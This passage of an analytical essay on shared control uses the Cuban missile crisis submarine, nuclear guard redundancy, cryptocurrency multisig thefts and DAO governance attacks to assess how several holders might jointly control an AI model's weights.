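Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Orlov said Savitsky calmed down and decided to surface after talking to the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and to Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade. In the popular version, all three had to agree to a launch, and only Arkhipov refused.

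Orlov described a captain who changed his mind after a conversation, and the popular version goes beyond that. At least one other submarine commander on the mission doubted that Savitsky gave the order at all. In his 1997 account, Arkhipov placed the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired. Former officers have also disagreed about their orders for using the torpedo and whose consent they needed.

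If Orlov was right, the case resembles the unilateralist's curse more than sabotage. Savitsky would have acted on a sincere but mistaken belief that the war had begun, and a calmer colleague restrained him. Unlike the junior nurses who gave way, Arkhipov was also well placed to object, because he held a senior post in the brigade and did not owe his position to the captain.

Even so, we can't tell from one disputed case how often a second officer would prevent a launch. People remember B-59 because it ended well, and it might have ended well without Arkhipov. The case is reasonable evidence that a second person can make a difference under extreme pressure, but it doesn't establish that a formal veto made the difference.

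### When more guards make a site less secure

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire for three reasons. Extra guards may introduce a single failure that defeats several safeguards at once, for example if one of them is working with the attackers. Guards may shirk because they expect others to do the job. An organisation that feels better protected may overcompensate by taking greater risks.

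In his reply, Bunn agrees that guards affect one another's performance but questions how strongly. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it reaches zero with six guards. Bunn finds it more plausible that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming the guards succeed or fail independently.

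| Number of guards | Each addition costs 15 points | Each addition costs 15% | Each addition costs 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in all three versions, but the versions differ on larger groups. Westbrook reports a 10% loss, which falls between Bunn's two milder assumptions, but that figure comes from pairs of nurses, so it can't show how five holders would behave.

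*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) reports a simulation of a security system as it gains guards, and supports two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common failures could make the system less secure, and shirking wasted effort and made the common failures worse. Overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they feel protected, did not make the system backfire. A simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions, but the field evidence fits the same pattern. Priming leads two nurses to make the same mistake, some nurses shirk, and at Minot several crews failed because of the same false belief. None of these cases clearly shows overcompensation.

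With deliberate insiders, the effect of adding people depends on what one person can do alone. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, a force of five has a 4.9% chance of including at least one, and a force of twenty has an 18% chance. The larger force is more dangerous if any guard can open the vault alone, just as extra copies of a model are dangerous if any holder can publish one. But Bunn points out that a larger force can also put two people on every critical task, which a small one may not be able to do. One traitor could be disastrous if five guards faced three attackers, but would probably make little difference if there were twenty guards.

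Bunn also warns against expanding in a hurry. A site that needs many guards quickly may shorten background checks and training, and so hire people who pose an insider threat. A group that recruits holders for an AI model just to reach an impressive number could make the same mistake.

Bunn suggests settling such questions with data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites. Westbrook's team tested for honest mistakes in a similar way, by planting errors. Holders of an AI model could run both kinds of test, and many would pass only one. They could occasionally slip a flawed test report into the approval process to see who notices, and they could have someone pose as a holder's own director and demand a key share.

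## Thefts and losses under shared cryptographic keys

Thieves constantly try to steal digital money, including from accounts that several people control together. When they succeed, anyone can see on the public blockchain that the coins have moved, and the operator usually has to explain what went wrong. These losses are the largest public record of k-of-n rules under attack.

Several of the biggest thefts involved bridges, which let people use a coin from one blockchain on another. A bridge locks up the original coin and issues an IOU on the second blockchain, so one set of keys can control a lot of money. The research firm Chainalysis estimated that thieves had taken more than $1 billion from bridges before the Harmony theft of June 2022, as Fortune (2022) reported.

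| Case | Approvals required | Loss | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, November 2017 | Varied by account | About $150 million, frozen | A program that all the accounts shared |
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | About $620 million | One company's systems |
| Harmony, June 2022 | 2 of 5 | About $100 million | One company's key storage |
| Multichain, July 2023 | Several servers jointly | Over $127 million | One person's cloud account |
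| Bybit, February 2025 | 3 signers | About $1.5 billion | The display the signers relied on |
| Chainflip, November 2026 | 100 of 150 | About $12.6 million | A software library the validators shared |

### Several keys in one organisation

The games company Sky Mavis runs the Ronin blockchain for its game Axie Infinity. In March 2022, a withdrawal from Ronin's bridge needed approval from any five of nine computers called validators. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), an attacker gained control of five and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar.

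Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. The attacker also used a fifth, which was run by a separate organisation, Axie DAO. In November 2021, Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign certain transactions on its behalf while Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users. The arrangement ended a month later, but nobody withdrew the permission, so anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems could get five signatures.

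Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into any one organisation, independently of the others. If nine organisations had each held one of Ronin's keys, the attacker would have captured five or more about once in 30,000 tries. With four keys at Sky Mavis, the attacker has to break into Sky Mavis and any one of the other five holders, which raises the chance to 1.1%. The leftover permission raises it to 5%, the same as if Sky Mavis had held all the money alone.

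Ronin at first called its small number of validators the root cause of the theft. *Back to Building*, its later report, set a target of 21 validators within three months and more than 100 in the long run. Adding validators helps only if other organisations run them. If Sky Mavis ran ten of the 21 validators and could still sign for an eleventh, it would again have a majority.

Ronin also raised the threshold from five approvals to eight, which would have left this attacker three signatures short. It had chosen five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network or got stuck. If each validator is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others, a 5-of-9 rule blocks withdrawals about 0.003% of the time and an 8-of-9 rule about 7%. Operators with a high threshold notice the inconvenience every week, but they may go years without seeing the danger of a low one. The holders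 of an AI model would probably be tempted to lower their threshold for the same reason.

Harmony, another blockchain company, lost about $100 million from its Horizon bridge three months after the Ronin theft. The bridge had five keys and needed only two signatures, according to the security firm Halborn. Even if five independent organisations had held the keys, an attacker with a 5% chance of breaking into each would have had a 2.3% chance of capturing at least two. Requiring three signatures would have reduced the chance of capturing enough keys to 0.12%.

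But Harmony stored the keys itself. Before the company had explained the theft, The Block's *Harmony's $100 million hacker took control of its multi-signature wallet, analysts say* quoted an outside expert who concluded that the attacker controlled the shared account. Harmony then confirmed, in a statement quoted by Security Affairs, that someone had accessed and decrypted several keys. The company had encrypted each key twice and made sure that no single machine could read more than one. Diffuser's *Kill Chain*, a later summary of Harmony's account, traces the break-in to one developer who was deceived. Keeping the keys on separate machines protects against a thief who breaks into one machine, but much less against one who breaks into the company's internal systems.

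Multichain, a bridge whose servers signed jointly with pieces of one key, fell furthest short of what it promised. Fantom Foundation, a customer, later sued. The judge in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (High Court of Singapore, 2024) summarises Fantom's claim that Multichain's terms described the servers as "incapable of one-person control".

According to Multichain's statement of July 2023, which Binance reposted, all these servers ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account. Chinese police had taken him from his home on 21 May, and nobody else on the team could log in. Within days some users' transfers were stuck, and the team could not fix the problem. On 7 July, someone moved over $127 million out of the bridge. Dependence on one person had caused a wrongful block in May and contributed to the loss in July.

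Multichain did not defend the lawsuit, so the judge relied mainly on Fantom's version of events and made no finding on whether it was right. But the most important fact, the description of the cloud account, came from Multichain itself rather than from the lawsuit. An independent security researcher told DL News that people could easily have found out that the bridge relied on a single cloud account or a single legal entity. Organisations offered a share in controlling an AI model could likewise ask, before they join, who can log in to the servers and whose name the account is in.

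### Separate people, shared software

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit gave its keys to separate people and still lost about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, in February 2025. Three people, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, had to approve each transfer from the offline wallet that was robbed. They signed through a web page provided by the wallet company Safe. The page displayed a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. Sygnia and Verichains, the security firms that investigated for Bybit, traced the false display to Safe's systems and found no break-in at Bybit. Safe said that the attackers had compromised a computer belonging to one of its developers.

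Nobody had to steal a key, so better key storage would have made no difference. The signers' hardware devices could have served as a separate check, but they showed the transaction in a form that is hard for people to read. The signers were like five holders relying on one misleading test report, except that at Bybit somebody had falsified the information deliberately. A fourth signer looking at the same page would probably have signed too, but one who decoded the transaction with different software, on a different computer, would have had a good chance of stopping it.

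Holders who approve uses of an AI model would face the same problem. They might see a request to run a safety evaluation when the machine holding the weights is about to do something else. Each holder therefore needs an independent way to confirm what the machine will do.

Chainflip, a service for swapping coins between blockchains, split its signing key among 150 validators and needed 100 of them to sign, according to Molly White, who keeps a running record of cryptocurrency failures. It also replaced the key every three days. On 21 November 2026 an attacker still took about $12.6 million, nearly everything in its Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults.

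White wrote before anyone had published a cause. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) gave one on 23 November. A flaw in a third-party networking library in the validators' software let the attacker copy key shares from the validators' machines. With enough shares, the attacker could sign without the network's involvement. Chainflip is still investigating and has not fully confirmed some of these steps.

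If the 150 validators failed independently, even an attacker with a 50% chance of breaking into each machine would reach the threshold of 100 only about once in 37,000 tries. The theft is therefore strong evidence that they did not fail independently, as we would expect if they all ran software with the same flaw.

Replacing the key every three days did not help either, because the attacker first registered with the network less than 20 hours before taking the bitcoin. Frequent replacement helps against a thief who gathers shares over weeks or months. It would be less useful for an AI model, because someone who had already decrypted the weights would no longer need the key.

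Holders can limit the damage from a shared flaw by using different software. A k-of-n rule tolerates k − 1 stolen shares or n − k absences, so the number of holders using the same program should not exceed either limit. For Chainflip, the limits are 99 stolen shares and 50 absences. Its network would meet both if 50 validators used each of three unrelated programs, since a flaw in any one program would leave 100 validators working. Under a 3-of-5 rule, no more than two holders should use the same program, so five holders also need at least three programs.

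Two programs cannot meet both limits at any threshold, because at least half the holders must use the same one. This reasoning also applies to cloud providers, testing firms and anything else that several holders might share. But writing and maintaining three separate programs takes far more work than one, and each may have its own flaws.

### Powers outside the threshold

Some losses occur because a person can affect an account without holding any of its keys. Parity Technologies, a software company, offered multisig accounts on the Ethereum blockchain and let the owners choose their own keys and thresholds. All the accounts of one version depended on the same program. On 6 November 2017 an outsider took ownership of that program and deleted it, which froze 587 accounts that held 513,774 ether, then worth about $150 million.

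The person said it was an accident, and nobody profited from it. But the owners lost access to their funds as completely as if they had been stolen. Even if every owner signed a payment, it would not go through. This was an enormous wrongful block, and no choice of threshold could have prevented it. Parity admitted in its report on the incident that a contributor had recommended a change months earlier that would have closed the gap. The company had considered the change a convenience and left it for a later update.

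Ethereum's users could have restored the money only by changing the rules of the whole blockchain. Developers proposed such a change in 2018, but the community did not adopt it. Some users objected that rescuing one group of owners would undermine the promise that nobody can rewrite the ledger. The holders of an AI model may face a similar choice about whether to keep an emergency way around the threshold. An override could let them recover from a loss like Parity's, but whoever controlled it could also ignore their votes.

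In a smaller loss in November 2026, about $6.45 million left a Safe multisig in one transaction, apparently through a power that the account's owners had deliberately delegated. Basis Desk's *Safe Wallet Drained of $6.45M via Compromised Key* (2026) reports an explanation from Johannes Moormann, a co-founder of Zodiac, whose software lets the owners of such an account give a single key limited powers. Moormann said the transaction came from one of these keys and fell within the permissions the owners had set, so it did not need the usual number of signatures. His explanation deserves some caution because Basis Desk's articles are written by AI, the statement is second-hand, and nobody has publicly identified the owner.

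The leftover permission at Ronin was also a power outside the threshold, because nobody could tell from the 5-of-9 rule that one holder could sign for another. Such powers tend to arise for sensible reasons. Sky Mavis needed to serve a rush of users, and an account's owners may not want to gather several signatures for every small payment. These powers become dangerous when they are broader than their purpose requires or remain in place after it has ended.

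A group that shares control of an AI model could look for these powers by listing everyone who can update the software, replace a holder, lower the threshold or restore a backup. If one administrator can restore an unencrypted backup of the weights, the group is under an any-one rule, even if its contract requires more approvals. An expiry date on every special permission would also help. If Axie DAO's permission had lapsed automatically in December 2021, the attacker would have had only four of the five signatures needed the following March.

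### Capture, or a holder acting alone?

Outsiders captured enough keys to meet the threshold at Ronin, Harmony and Chainflip. The FBI attributed the Ronin and Harmony thefts to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation. At Bybit, the attackers deceived the real signers instead of taking their keys. At Parity, one outsider without any keys froze the funds.

Multichain is harder to classify because it is not established who moved the money on 7 July. According to the company, the chief executive's sister then transferred the remaining user assets in one of the bridge's pools to accounts she controlled, and told the team afterwards that she was preserving them. Police took her into custody a few days later, and the team did not know what had become of those assets.

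If the company reported her motive accurately, her case is the closest of these to that of the well-meaning individual in the unilateralist's curse. She may even have been right, since someone had already emptied much of the bridge. But she wasn't one of the people meant to share control. Her family had regained access to the cloud account through the chief executive's home computer. The arrangement had in effect become an any-one rule for anyone who could log in.

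None of the six cases clearly involves a legitimate key holder who acted without the others. This may be partly because thresholds, which exist to prevent such action, worked. It is also possible that an insider was behind a theft that looked like an outside attack, since a key produces the same signature whether an outsider stole it or its holder misused it.

Cases involving money are a poor test of the unilateralist's curse. The people who guard a bridge rarely have an honest disagreement about whether draining it would benefit its users, whereas the holders of an AI model might well disagree about whether releasing it would do good. The thefts are useful evidence about capture and shared failures, but they provide almost no evidence about how often an optimistic holder would release a model.

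### Losses with a single custodian

The largest theft was from Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange, which held its customers' money itself. It lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026. The next day, the company said in its *Security Incident Update* that it had found no evidence that anyone had obtained a private key. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises the company's fuller explanation from early November. The attackers had compromised several employees' devices, which let them reach an internal service that signed transactions for Binance's wallets. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

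Exchanges keep part of their money in wallets that can pay out without human approval, so that customers don't have to wait (Donnelly 2026, *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*). Binance has publicly described the signing service but not how many keys or approvals it relied on, so the theft is not a clean test of one key against several. As at Bybit, the keys were apparently safe, but the attackers could get a signature for a transaction the company had never intended. An enclave that held an AI model and obeyed every request from one internal service would have the same weakness. Donnelly says that another exchange, Bitget, lost $387 million "the same way" in September 2026.

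Binance's loss was more than twice the total of the six losses in the table. This is weaker evidence for shared control than it may seem, because a theft can't exceed the amount available to steal, and Binance held far more money than any of the bridges. Chainflip's attacker took almost the entire balance of two vaults and got only $12.6 million. The same flaw could have cost $6 billion if Chainflip had held that much.

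Single custodians can also steal. QuadrigaCX, a Canadian exchange, collapsed in 2019 after the death of its founder, Gerald Cotten, who had run it almost alone. The Ontario Securities Commission concluded in 2020 that most of the customers' losses came from fraud by Cotten, including about 115 million Canadian dollars that he lost through fraudulent trading on the platform. A rule requiring even one independent approval would have made his fraud much harder. A fair comparison therefore has to count the insider frauds that shared keys prevent, although prevented frauds never appear in a list of thefts.

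### Noticing a theft and stopping it

Sky Mavis did not discover the Ronin theft for six days. It had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals, and learned of the loss only when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. The theft of an AI model would not be discovered even this way, because copying the weights leaves the original in place and every holder could go on using the model without noticing.

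Chainflip's automatic monitor posted a warning eight minutes after the attacker took the first bitcoin. But the company was still testing the monitor, which had produced false alarms, and had not yet connected it to the system that alerts staff. The attacker emptied the Ethereum vault 22 minutes after the warning. Nobody responded to a second warning either, and a team member raised the alarm an hour after the theft began.

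A prompt response might not have saved the second vault. The second theft came 22 minutes after the first warning, and Chainflip took 29 minutes to replace the stolen key once a responder was online. A better-rehearsed team might have been quicker. Binance noticed the first large transfers, worth almost $400 million, but it also lost time because staff had to work out on the spot how to revoke the attackers' access.

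Both companies could still limit some of the damage. Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion, and the company promised to cover all customers' losses. Sky Mavis raised $150 million from investors to help repay Ronin's users. Nobody can freeze or refund stolen weights, so holders of a model should put more effort into preventing theft than into responding to it. They can still prepare to respond to slower thefts. Moving a very large file takes longer than moving money on a blockchain, so an alarm might help if a named person is ready to act on it.

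### Why a list of thefts gives no failure rate

This list leaves out every shared account that nobody has robbed, so we can't conclude from it that shared keys don't work. To get a failure rate, we would need to divide the number of losses by the number of accounts at risk and the time they were exposed.

The same number of thefts can support either side, depending on how many shared accounts and single custodians there were. Suppose thieves robbed five shared accounts and two single custodians over a decade. If there were 500 shared accounts and 50 single custodians, thieves robbed 1% of the shared accounts and 4% of the custodians. If there were 50 shared accounts and 500 single custodians, the figures would be 10% and 0.4%.

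The list can also mislead about how common shared weaknesses are among groups of key holders. A single shared weakness was decisive in all six cases, but groups with independent holders would hardly ever fail, so they would hardly ever appear in the record even if they were common. In the earlier example of a 3-of-5 group, with a 5% chance of capture for each holder and a 20% chance that the holders share a weakness, 92% of captures happen through that weakness.

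That is encouraging for anyone who can achieve real independence, but it doesn't show how many groups do. Thieves may have tried and failed to rob thousands of multisigs with well-separated keys. Or most multisigs may have several keys in one company, and have avoided theft through luck or because they hold too little money to attract attention.

No published study seems to give the missing number for shared keys in a form that allows a fair comparison with single custodians. Researchers should be able to estimate part of it, because many multisigs are programs on a public blockchain. They could count these multisigs, record their thresholds and balances, and follow them for several years. They would need to compare accounts with similar balances, because thieves prefer rich targets, and separate wallets that pay out automatically from those that people guard by hand.

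Joint signatures such as Multichain's and Chainflip's can look like anyone else's, so outsiders may not be able to count these systems. The blockchain also doesn't reveal who holds each key. Five addresses might belong to five universities or to one employee with five devices. A count that ignored this would measure how often nominal 3-of-5 rules fail, but the holders of an AI model need to know how often such rules fail when five separate organisations hold the keys.

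Losses are hard to count. The deletion of Parity's shared program froze 587 accounts at once. Counting these as 587 separate failures would greatly exaggerate the amount of evidence, since one event caused them all. Small thefts may never become public, and a private custodian can sometimes cover a loss quietly.

Records of failed attacks would help too. Binance reported that it had stopped 57 attempts by North Korean hackers during 2026. If the October theft was the only attempt that succeeded, Binance stopped about 98% of the attempts it knew about and still lost $6.3 billion. A holder of a valuable AI model might face equally persistent attackers, so a small chance of failure per attempt could add up to a large one over a year. Insurers may be best able to work out these rates, because they have to keep records of customers who never make a claim.

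## Organisations run by token vote

An attacker trying to empty a shared account has to steal enough keys or deceive the people who hold them. In a DAO, the attacker may be able to buy control openly, because votes usually come with tokens that anyone can trade. If the holders of an AI model voted by token, the model's security would depend on who owned the tokens, how many owners voted, and what a vote could make happen.

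### From proposal to execution

*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations run by token vote usually make decisions. Members discuss an idea in a forum, someone turns it into a formal proposal, token owners vote, and a program checks the result. The decision then waits in a queue before the program carries it out.

Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, is a typical example. In 2024 it had ten million tokens, and anyone who controlled 25,000 of them could make a proposal. Members had two days to read it and about three days to vote. To pass, it needed a majority and a quorum of 400,000 tokens in favour. It took effect after two more days.

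Token owners can vote directly or lend their votes to a delegate, who follows the proposals on their behalf. This saves most owners a lot of reading, but it gives popular delegates a great deal of power.

The waiting period after a vote, known as a timelock, gives people a chance to notice a mistake. Madhwal and colleagues point out that it helps only if somebody can cancel the decision. In September 2021, Compound's voters approved a faulty upgrade that paid out tokens by mistake. The correction had to go through the same slow process, and nobody could simply undo the payments already made.

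### How few people decide

In *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs*, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2023) measured voting power in 21 DAOs on Ethereum. In 17 of them, fewer than ten participants held a majority. The table shows five of the 21.

| DAO, January 2023 | Token holders | Delegates | Delegates who together held a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniswap | 368,193 | 27,805 | 11 |
| Compound | 208,049 | 4,807 | 6 |
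| ENS | 64,290 | 11,834 | 19 |
| Gitcoin | 31,595 | 6,341 | 10 |
| Strike | 9,931 | 4 | 1 |

Many delegates got most of their votes from a single token owner, often themselves, so they were not representatives in the ordinary sense. These delegates held about 90% or more of the voting power at Compound and Uniswap, and about half at ENS and Gitcoin.

Delegated votes were also concentrated in more recent data, which Madhwal and colleagues collected from 54 DAOs in October 2026. In the median DAO, the largest delegate held 42% of the delegated votes, the largest five held 89% and the largest ten held 98%.

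Suppose 59 delegates vote on a harmful release, and each independently misjudges it 15.9% of the time. With equal votes, a majority would almost never approve it. If one delegate has 42% of the votes and the other 58 have 1% each, the group approves it about 9% of the time. That is lower than the 15.9% for one holder deciding alone, but higher than the 6.8% for three holders with equal votes.

The calculation assumes that everyone votes, which rarely happens. In the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues studied, recent votes drew 4.3% of all tokens on average. A newcomer who bought slightly more than that could outvote all the usual voters combined, provided the purchase also met the quorum.

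Quorums are meant to prevent a small group from deciding for everybody, but they often don't. Madhwal and colleagues could do the calculation for 38 DAOs. In 24 of them, a delegate had enough votes to meet the quorum alone, though that delegate could still lose the vote. In another 11, the quorum was higher than all the delegated votes combined, so no proposal could pass until more token owners delegated.

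These figures count addresses, not people, so power could be more or less concentrated than it looks. All 54 DAOs also had tokens that were traded and held their votes on a blockchain, so they don't represent every DAO.

Low turnout is not inevitable. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found that average turnout was 64% of voting power in a group of DAOs on the Internet Computer, another blockchain. Voters there can earn rewards for voting and can set their votes to follow someone else's automatically. The rewards probably raise turnout, but a vote that copies another adds no independent judgement.

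Delegation has a similar weakness when token owners stop paying attention. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) reports that 94% of those who delegated their votes on the Cardano blockchain never changed delegate, even when the delegate had become inactive. The paper also notes that if only a fifth of the voting power is active, about 13% of the total is enough to meet a 67% threshold.

Absent voters can also block a decision. A Cardano member asked for the return of a deposit trapped by a software fault, and 129 delegates voted in favour and five against. The request failed for the third time because it got 65.2% of delegates' voting power and needed 67%, as DRepTalk reports in *Ikigai's ₳103,000 reimbursement goes unpaid for the third time*. The votes against came to just over 1% of the total, so the request failed mainly because other delegates did not vote.

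### The DAO, Beanstalk and Compound

The first well-known DAO, named The DAO, raised about $150 million worth of ether in 2016 to invest by vote. In June, before it had made any investments, an attacker used a flaw in its software to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The attacker did not need voters' approval, so no voting rule would have prevented the theft.

The DAO's own rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about what to do. Many wanted to rewrite the ledger to return investors' money. Others objected that the software had done what its code allowed and that nobody should rewrite the ledger. Some users later raised the same objection to rewriting it over Parity's frozen accounts.

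An informal poll found 87% in favour of a reversal, but holders of only about 5.5% of all ether took part, and a single address supplied a quarter of the votes in favour. In July most of the people running Ethereum's software switched to a new version that moved the money back. Those who refused kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic. The theft still stands on that ledger, so even this reversal worked only for people who accepted it.

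Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar, lost about $182 million in April 2022. It had an emergency procedure that let holders of two-thirds of the voting power carry out a proposal after one day. An attacker borrowed roughly $1 billion for a few seconds, enough to reach that threshold, and passed a proposal that emptied the reserves. The attacker repaid the loan and kept about $80 million.

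Beanstalk had a two-thirds threshold, but it counted the votes of anyone who held the necessary assets at that moment, even if they had borrowed them. Many DAOs count only tokens that voters held before voting began. This stops people from voting with tokens borrowed for a few seconds, but they can still buy tokens earlier and sell them after the vote. *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023) mentions preliminary evidence that some voters held tokens only for the length of one proposal.

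Beanstalk's procedure was also too broad, because it allowed any change at all. A power only to stop payments for a day would have been much less useful to the attacker. When Beanstalk restarted a few months later, its members gave control of changes to a multisig held by a few known people instead of leaving it to an open vote.

At Compound, people disagreed about whether an attack had taken place. In July 2024 a group known as the Golden Boys, led by a large investor who used the name Humpy, proposed moving 499,000 tokens, worth about $24 million, from the treasury into an investment product the group had created. Two earlier versions had not gone through, but the third passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636.

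Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, had warned that the proposal might be an attempt to capture the DAO. The proposal's supporters said that it would earn a return for token owners and that they had followed the rules. They won the vote with less than 7% of all tokens. Their margin of 48,555 tokens was worth about $2.3 million, roughly a tenth of the sum at stake.

The waiting period gave the two sides time to negotiate. Humpy agreed to cancel the transfer, and in return Compound's leading members backed a plan to share some of the service's reserves with token owners. The treasury kept its tokens, but that depended on a deal a few people made after the vote.

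Compound shows why capture is hard to define when votes are for sale. An investor who buys enough tokens to win a vote has usually followed the rules, whereas everyone would agree that one of five universities had broken them if it secretly gained control of two others' key shares. The holders of an AI model would therefore need to decide in advance how many votes one party may have, and know who controls each address so that they could enforce the limit.

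### Neutron

Neutron was a blockchain that hosted applications built by other teams. It entered a maintenance phase in June 2026, and its tokens had become very cheap. On 22 September, someone who had spent $20,200 on tokens passed a proposal that gave them control of two of the applications. The applications held $9.5 million in all, as White explains in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*.

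The cost of a majority was unrelated to the value of what it controlled. Antipov (2026), in *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак*, cites the security firm GoPlus's estimate that the tokens locked up for voting were worth about $113,000. These tokens protected assets worth about 83 times as much. The attacker's purchase cost less than a fifth of that $113,000, so the attack presumably also relied on most owners not voting.

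The applications had their own multisig, but Antipov explains that a vote of the whole network could override it. The signers could therefore lose control without making a mistake. Like the leftover permission at Ronin, this power lay outside the threshold, but it was a basic part of how Neutron worked.

Other people then limited the damage by acting quickly together. Pausing Neutron trapped about $5 million, according to *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (Toon, 2026). The attacker had moved some of the assets to the Cosmos Hub, a neighbouring blockchain, whose validators also stopped their network. This trapped another 1.2 million ATOM, the Hub's currency, worth over $2.2 million. The attacker got away with about $1.8 million.

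While the Hub was down, its validators agreed to move the trapped ATOM to a multisig run by several of their companies so that they could return it. (White puts the amount at 1.73 million ATOM, but Antipov's figure of 1,227,121 agrees with Toon's.) They didn't need the attacker's consent, because the blockchain is a shared record and the people who maintain it can reassign a coin if enough of them agree.

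The Hub's rules also make stopping easier than acting. Validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power must approve each new block of transactions, so those with a little over a third can halt the network by withholding approval. Restarting it with a change to the ledger takes more than two-thirds.

The pause stopped everyone from using the Hub for over 24 hours, although the Hub itself had no fault. Its members had voted the year before to end their formal tie to Neutron, so its users lost access for the sake of a network they no longer had any part in running.

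### Emergency councils

Pausing Neutron and the Hub took a lot of coordination between companies. Many DAOs instead give a small group the power to act immediately. These groups, with names such as guardian or security council, usually control a multisig that can pause a service or cancel a decision before it takes effect.

Aave, another lending service, used such a power in November 2023 after learning of a weakness in its software. Its guardians paused the affected markets, and the token voters then decided how to reopen them. Madhwal and colleagues treat this as the intended division of labour, in which a few people can contain a problem quickly but only the wider group can resolve it. They present the case as an illustration, and one success can't show how often such councils work.

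The speed matters because repairs can take much longer than a pause. In August 2026, Cosmos Labs, which maintains software used by many blockchains, released a fix for a serious fault without describing the danger. The first attack came about 20 hours later. The Block's *Cosmos Labs says it wrongly cleared the bug* (2026) quotes a complaint that this was too little time to coordinate an upgrade across 38 independent validators. Validators are harder to capture when they are independent, but they also take longer to make repairs.

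The main objection to emergency councils is that they bring back the concentration of power that token voting was supposed to remove. A thief or a government needs to pressure only a handful of people. Emergency powers can also be broad. After a 2025 attack on Shibarium, a blockchain linked to the Shiba Inu currency, Shiba Inu's *Shibarium update* announced a new control that can block a flagged address from locking up tokens, withdrawing them or collecting rewards. This helps against an attacker, but whoever flags addresses could also use it against an ordinary opponent.

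A council also has to choose whose losses to reverse. Secret Network asked the team behind another blockchain, Axelar, to freeze about $770,000 that a thief had moved there, and says the team declined. But in November 2025, Berachain's validators halted their network to recover users' money, as The Block reported in *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* (2025). Users can't easily know beforehand whether their losses will be reversed.

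Another worry is moral hazard: people may take greater risks if they expect a rescue. Bloomberg's *DeFi Rescue Hurts Anti-Wall Street Pitch After $10 Billion Run* (2026) describes this concern about an effort by Aave's founder and allied projects to restore withdrawals after a theft elsewhere caused a run on Aave. That was a financial rescue, not a pause, but holders of a model could likewise become careless about approvals if they expected a council to catch their mistakes.

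These objections are much weaker if the council can only block actions. Madhwal and colleagues suggest looking at what a council can affect, what allows it to act, how long its measures last, and whether token voters can review them or replace its members. A council that could pause a model for three days, after which the token holders must vote, would gain little power over the model's release, but one that could install new software on the machine holding the weights might be able to release the model by itself.

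### AI projects with tokens

Several AI projects have tokens, and some let token owners vote. These owners can usually decide much less about a model than the word "governance" suggests. In 2024, for example, owners of Fetch.ai and SingularityNET tokens voted to merge their currencies as part of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, a group of projects that want AI to be decentralised. The decision was about money and gave nobody a share in control of a model's weights.

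Token voters can also influence which models exist by paying for research or computers and by changing the rewards for people who contribute models. But a blockchain program on its own can carry out only decisions about things on the blockchain, such as tokens. The weights of a large model sit on ordinary servers, so a vote to publish or withhold them is in practice a request to whoever runs the servers. It isn't clear that voters in any well-known project have more power than this over a release.

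A theft in September 2026 illustrates that a vote may have little to do with security. White reports in *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects* that one attacker made about $2.25 million within a day from Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and NuNet, all part of the alliance. The attacker took assets from sixteen wallets, including almost $290,000 from a contract for paying staff, and created new tokens without permission.

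White mentions no vote and no stolen model. Security researchers inferred from the number of wallets that the attacker had significant access to the systems of all three companies. If an attacker had an independent 5% chance of breaching each company, they would breach all three about once in 8,000 tries. The companies may therefore have shared some weakness, though the attacker could also have chosen related targets and worked on each until the attack succeeded. Either way, the three allied companies did not provide three independent barriers.

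### From tokens to weights

Cheap votes are a bigger problem when they control a model than when they control a treasury. An investor who loots a DAO usually destroys the value of its tokens, which is some deterrent if the votes were expensive. Someone who buys votes to get hold of a dangerous model may not care what the tokens are worth afterwards. Tokens can also become nearly worthless when people lose interest in a project, as happened at Neutron, while an old model may still be able to do harm. Giving one vote each to a fixed list of organisations avoids an open market in votes, although an attacker could still bribe the organisations.

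Low turnout would also be dangerous. White, in *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks*, describes a financial project where only two wallets voted on whether to close it. An earlier vote with similarly low turnout had handed the project to a new group, and the project's wallets later moved about $8.3 million without explanation. A rule for releasing a model should therefore require approval from a share of all holders, not just of those who vote. The drawback, as the Cardano deposit shows, is that absent holders will sometimes block a good release.

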